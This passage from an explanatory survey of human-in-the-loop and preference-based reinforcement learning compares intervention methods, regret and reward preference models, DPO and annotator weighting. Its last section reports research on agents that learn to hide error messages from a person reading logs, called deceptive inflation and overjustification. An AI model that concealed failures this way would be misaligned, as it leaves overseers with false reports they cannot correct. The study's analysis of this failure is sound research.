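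Luo and colleagues' tests of the separate parts are more informative. Removing the floor and ranking losses cut success on the cable task from 95% to 46.7%, and removing the fence cut it by 18.3 points. But on the gear task, the robot did better without the fence, reaching 100% success in about half the steps, so the fence can also keep a robot from better actions. Adding a penalty for every departure from the reference inside the fence cut success on the cable task from 90% to 45%, though each version had only one training run.

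### Copying only what scores higher

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, avoid the search for the highest value altogether. Their critic learns from recorded returns, the discounted reward that actually followed each short sequence of actions. It does not use its own estimate of the next state, so one overrated action cannot raise the values of earlier ones. For each state in the training batch, the method then compares only two candidates, the policy's present action and the action stored in the data:

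a* = whichever of the two has the higher Q

policy loss = [π(s) − a*]²

If the critic rates the policy's action at 0.6 and the stored one at 0.8, the policy moves towards the stored action. If the policy's action scores higher, the loss is zero and the policy doesn't change. A critic that overrates the policy's action can therefore stop the policy from learning a better one, but it cannot move the policy towards actions that aren't stored. To surpass the person, the robot has to find better actions through its own exploration and then copy them.

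On a real USB insertion task, the best version of the new method reached 99% success in 30 minutes, and HIL-SERL reached 100% in about five hours. In two simulated tasks, the best version took 0.32 and 0.38 hours, compared with 3.19 and 3.85 for HIL-SERL. The simulated comparison somewhat favors the new method, because its times start at the first saved checkpoint while HIL-SERL's cover the whole recorded training time. Wang and Wang list experiments that would separate the effect of the critic from that of selective copying, but have not yet reported them.

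One weakness of recorded returns is that they include the benefit of the driver's rescues. Suppose the car drifts to the edge, the driver rescues it, and it arrives ten steps later. At a discount of 0.99, the drift gets a return of about 0.9, just as a careful step would. A critic trained on these returns estimates how well things go with a rescuer present, which overstates how well the agent will do alone. Luo and colleagues make this criticism in the ReF-HIL paper.

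### When people do not intervene as expected

RLIF depends on people stepping in when the agent's prospects are about to worsen. To test how consistent this timing is, Zhang and colleagues showed two operators 100 videos of failing robots, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

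The robot in the RLIF experiments acted ten times a second, so a delay of 3.3 seconds puts the penalty 33 steps after the mistake. Temporal-difference learning can still pass the penalty back, and at a discount of 0.99 the mistake would receive 72% of it. But every step in between receives at least that much, including any sensible attempt to recover. PVP does not correct for delays, and it labels only the moments after the person has taken over.

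The person's action also has to be better than the agent's, though not necessarily optimal. PVP is the most exposed here because it assigns +1 to whatever the person does, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor human driving damages learning. They also give a bound on how often the shared system does something the person does not want during training:

expected discounted number of unwanted actions ≤ (κ + εψ)/(1 − γ)

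κ is the rate of unwanted actions that the person fails to stop, ε is the rate of errors in the person's own actions, and ψ is the share of time under human control. With κ = 1%, ε = 5%, ψ = 37% and a discount of 0.99, the bound is 2.85. If the person misses 3% of unwanted actions instead of 1%, it rises to 4.85, so inattention can matter more than clumsy driving.

Inattention also tests the assumption that no intervention means approval, a form of the problem with silence in the Pac-Man and dog studies. In RLIF, a step that nobody interrupts earns 0, the highest reward there is. If the operator dozes off, reckless behaviour looks perfect, and a robot that stands still without provoking a takeover has nothing left to learn. The other methods fail in different ways:

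| Method | Badly timed takeovers | Poor human actions | Mistakes that nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF | Penalty falls on the wrong steps | Limited harm if the timing is good | Count as perfect behaviour |
| PVP | Labels miss the original mistake | Receive a value of +1 | Receive no −1 and may gain value from a later rescue |
| HIL-SERL | No false label, but less useful data | Slow learning until task reward corrects them | Task reward reveals them if the task fails |
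| ReF-HIL | Sound actions may rank below the reference | The fence may exclude better actions | Task reward reveals them if the task fails |
| Max-Q selective imitation | No false label, but rescues hide mistakes | Policy copies them only if they score higher | Recorded returns reveal them if the task fails |

The last three methods can work with an imperfect supervisor because they check behaviour against a task reward. For inserting a plug, a classifier that recognises success is enough to provide that reward. If the robot inserts the plug but scratches the case, the classifier would not detect the scratch, and only a person who stepped in when it happened could supply that information.

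## What changes when people compare behaviours and there is no task reward?

A camera can check whether a plug is in its socket, but no simple program can recognise a helpful reply or a good summary, so designers often do without a task reward for such tasks. They show a person two stretches of behaviour, called segments, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the choices. The agent then learns to maximise the fitted reward. Christiano and colleagues popularised this method in 2017, and the developers of ChatGPT and other language models adopted it. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a score for each whole run. Pref-GUIDE turns ratings into comparisons.

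This arrangement would benefit the garden robot's owner, because there is no reward for speed to compete with her dislike of trampled flowers. But any systematic mistake in her choices becomes part of the robot's goal.

### Two models of a choice

To fit a reward function, the designer needs a formula for how likely each choice is. The usual one gives each segment a score and applies the logistic function to the difference:

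Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[score(B) − score(A)])

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In most work, the score is the sum of the rewards in the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose regret instead, which measures how far the actions fell short of the best ones available:

summed reward: score = r₁ + r₂ + …

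regret: score = A\*(s₁,a₁) + A\*(s₂,a₂) + …

A\* is the advantage under the best policy, so it is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. COACH instead assumes an advantage relative to the agent's current policy.

Their test task, a delivery van on a grid, shows how the two models can give different results. Each move gives a reward of −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, and reaching the destination gives +50. Suppose in one segment the van starts five moves from the destination and drives two cells further away. In the other, it crosses two brick cells because every way around them would give a lower total reward.

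| | Drives away on ordinary road | Crosses brick on the best route |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −4 |
| Summed advantage | −4 | 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, summed-reward model | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of being preferred, regret model | 2% | 98% |

Driving away loses 2 in reward and leaves the van two moves further from its goal, which loses another 2 later. The summed-reward model doesn't count that later loss.

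The models' predictions also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of +9 or −10 with equal probability, and declining it gives 0. The gamble loses 0.5 on average, so the regret model predicts that a person will prefer declining to gambling 62% of the time, even after seeing the gamble win. The summed-reward model predicts that the person will almost always prefer the winning gamble.

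A person who always picks the larger summed reward would rank winning above declining and declining above losing, whether the prize was 9 or 11. But gambling is the best policy only if the prize is 11, so nobody could work out the best policy from these choices. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited supply of regret-based choices is always enough to identify it.

They also collected 1,812 choices from 50 people who had learned the van task, with rewards expressed in dollars. The regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for chance. The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often when there were few choices to learn from, but both models always did so when there were many. This modest advantage comes from a single task, and the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood it. *Influencing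 Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead tries to make people's choices fit the model.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If people choose by regret, many systems fit the wrong model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the consequences. The reward-based and regret-based models both add up one number per step and compare the totals. So if the choices came from advantages, the numbers that explain them best are advantages, even if the designer calls them rewards.

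With exact advantages, the mistake does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so the highest possible total is 0, and an agent achieves it only by taking a best action at every step. The advantage is also the reward that potential-based shaping produces when the potential equals the optimal state value. The agent does not need reinforcement learning, because it can take the highest-scoring action in each state, as TAMER does.

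People's choices do not completely determine the fitted numbers. Adding the same constant to every step raises the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same, but the best policy can change. If the van drives into a house, it stays where it is and loses one move, for an advantage of −1. Suppose the fitted numbers are all 1.5 too high. Each bump then scores +0.5, and the van can repeat it for ever, whereas five perfect moves to the destination score 7.5 in total and end the run. An agent that maximises the total will keep bumping into the house, but one that takes the action with the highest number will still deliver, because the constant doesn't change the order of the actions.

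To reduce this problem, Knox and colleagues let segments continue past the end of a run, with dummy steps that earn 0. A segment that reaches the destination early then contains fewer real steps than the segment it is compared with, so the constant no longer cancels. This moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

In 1,080 training runs on small grids, one agent treated the fitted advantages as rewards and another took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the total reward available from going round a loop predicted which agent would do better. If a loop had a positive total, the reward-maximising agent avoided ending the episode, and if all loops had negative totals, it tried to end it. Q-learning also learned faster from the fitted advantages than from the true reward, as expected with a well-shaped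 reward. The experiments used simulated regret-based choices, so they can explain the common method's success only to the extent that people choose this way.

### Learning the policy directly

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, skip the step of learning rewards or advantages. They assume that the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, with a weight α. The best policy and its advantages then determine each other:

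A\*(s,a) = α ln π\*(a|s)

The designer can therefore put the policy's log-probabilities into the regret model. With α = 1 and no discounting, a segment's score is the logarithm of the product of its action probabilities. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 50% and 40%, and those in the rejected segment 50% and 10%. The products are 0.2 and 0.05, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the first segment is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 80%. Training adjusts the policy to raise this chance, without needing a critic. The arbitrary constant disappears because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

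With limited data, many policies fit people's choices equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's score by a number between 0 and 1. Raising the probabilities of all recorded actions then improves the fit, which keeps the policy close to the data.

On six simulated robot-arm tasks, a trained program supplied regret-based choices. Contrastive preference learning did better on five of them than a method that fits a reward and then learns action values from it. When the robot learned from images, training took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5. The results with human choices were more mixed:

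| Task and number of human choices | Contrastive preference learning | Fitted reward, then action values |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, 100 | 109.2 | 99.9 |
| Walker, 500 | 48.3 | 71.6 |
| Hopper, 100 | 109.1 | 88.6 |
| Hopper, 500 | 72.4 | 60.2 |

Hejna and colleagues suspect that the second Walker data set does not follow the regret model, because one person labelled it using rules planned in advance. If so, the weak result shows how much the method depends on its model of the person giving feedback.

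### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the version before preference training. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) gives two reasons. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to those for which the fitted reward is accurate, and it stops the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

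For a prompt x and an answer y, the model maximises the average of

r(x,y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

over the answers it produces. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π is from π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues derive the best policy in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023):

1. Writing r as β ln exp(r/β) turns the objective into −β times the average of ln[π / (π_ref × exp(r/β))].
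2. Dividing π_ref × exp(r/β) by its sum over all answers, Z(x), gives a probability distribution, π\*. The objective is now β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π, π\*).
3. Z(x) does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference model as a prior and the exponential as the evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same formula for whole runs of an agent.

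The formula has the same form as the product in Advise. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, their rewards are +2, 0 and −1, and β is 0.72. The exponentials are 16, 1 and 0.25, so the final probabilities are 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02. Advise gave the same probabilities in the earlier example with three actions and C = 0.8. In general, the two formulas agree if β = 1/ln[C/(1 − C)] and the net label count replaces the reward.

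In Advise, the factor that multiplies the feedback is learned from task reward and can become more certain over time, whereas the reference model stays fixed. Suppose the fitted reward mistakenly gives +5 to an answer with a reference probability of 1%, and 0 to all others. At β = 0.72, that answer's probability rises to 91%, and no later experience lowers it. Raising β to 2 limits the probability to 11%, but also weakens the effect of correct rewards. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at the same distance from the reference model, an explicit penalty increases the fitted reward but not the true reward.

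Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula to avoid fitting a separate reward. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β ln[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

When a person compares two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, so the developer can fit the language model directly to the choices. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their method in which each segment is one step long and both segments start in the same state. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses the same ratio to a reference policy to represent the advantage in longer segments.

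If each answer ends the task, summed reward and regret predict the same choices. In a conversation their predictions can differ, because a reply affects what the user asks next. Knox and colleagues (2023) note that developers still train the model to maximise the score of each reply alone, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. They find this hard to justify if the score is a reward, but sensible if it is an advantage, which already includes later effects.

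### A language model's scores as action values

A language model writes an answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. *From r to Q* (2024) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Since adding a token always leads to the same new text, every reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal action-value function, and the reward follows from the values:

r(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s′)

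For example, if choosing a token is worth 3 and the text it leads to is worth 2, the token itself earned 1.

A language model scores every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. At the penalised optimum, β times these scores can therefore serve as action values for a reward that includes β ln π_ref. Adding a constant to all the scores in one state changes the corresponding reward only by a potential-based shaping term.

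These action values come from people's choices rather than from the environmental rewards used to learn a Q-table. If annotators prefer a persuasive but false answer, its tokens will have high action values.

### Annotators who disagree

In standard DPO, a preference that won by three votes to two counts as much as a unanimous one. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each annotator's reliability by learning the probability that they vote for either answer or for a tie, given the true preference. Their method alternates between estimating these probabilities and estimating the true preferences, much as Yamagata and colleagues do for C.

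The method then weights each comparison by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. It computes the entropy H of the votes, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and sets

weight = ½ × [1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ)]

With λ = 1 and equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. The weight never falls below 0.5, so even a close vote counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard methods.

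Like Advise, the calculation assumes that annotators make errors independently, so if all five prefer an answer because it sounds confident, the comparison gets the highest weight. Yamagata and colleagues' agent could detect such a shared mistake from its own action values, but this calculation estimates the truth from the votes alone. Huang and colleagues point out that mathematics and programming problems usually have answers that can be checked, but most tasks that rely on human preferences do not.

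### Teachers who see only part of what happened

Careful, consistent annotators can also be wrong because they lack information. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that installs software while a person judges it from a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. The person knows this is possible and compares runs by their expected value given the log.

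Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −8 because nobody can fix it promptly, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. If the log shows no error and no success, the person thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it made no attempt. The expected value is 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 0 = −2. A hidden failure therefore looks better than a visible one, although it is worse, and the logistic model predicts that the person will prefer it 95% of the time. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent hides errors, so an agent trained on these choices learns to hide them. It would stop only if the person thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 5/8, or 62.5%.

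Problems can also arise when the person is too suspicious. If an installation is likely to fail, the agent should stop after the preparatory steps, but the person may think the resulting log hides a failure. The agent then attempts the installation anyway, with error messages visible, to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when an agent behaves worse in order to look good. They use the term deceptive inflation when a policy makes people overestimate it more without lowering its apparent value.

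They prove that whenever training on such choices leads to a policy that is not truly the best, the policy must show at least one of these faults compared with the best one. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that each state always produces the same observation. It starts from an identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The learned policy has a lower true value than the best policy, but at least as high an apparent value. Apparent value minus true value is therefore larger for the learned policy, so people must overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. The definition of deceptive inflation does not require the agent to have any intention.

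More annotators would not help if they all read the same log. They would all prefer the behaviour that hid the failure, and a method that gives more weight to agreement would weight their choice most heavily. If the agent also received the true value as task reward, it would learn from its own experience that hiding errors was worse.

Without a task reward, the designer can try to model what the person believes. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true values, even if the model is slightly wrong. In other cases, several sets of values explain the choices equally well. Suppose the person sees a successful installation and thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent had switched error messages off. If the person's choices imply an average value of 6, both kinds of success could be worth 6, or success with messages off could be worth 18 and ordinary success 2, since 0.25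 × 18 + 0.75 × 2 = 6. An agent that learns the second pair of values will switch the messages off. To rule out that pair, the designer would have to show the person which command the agent used.
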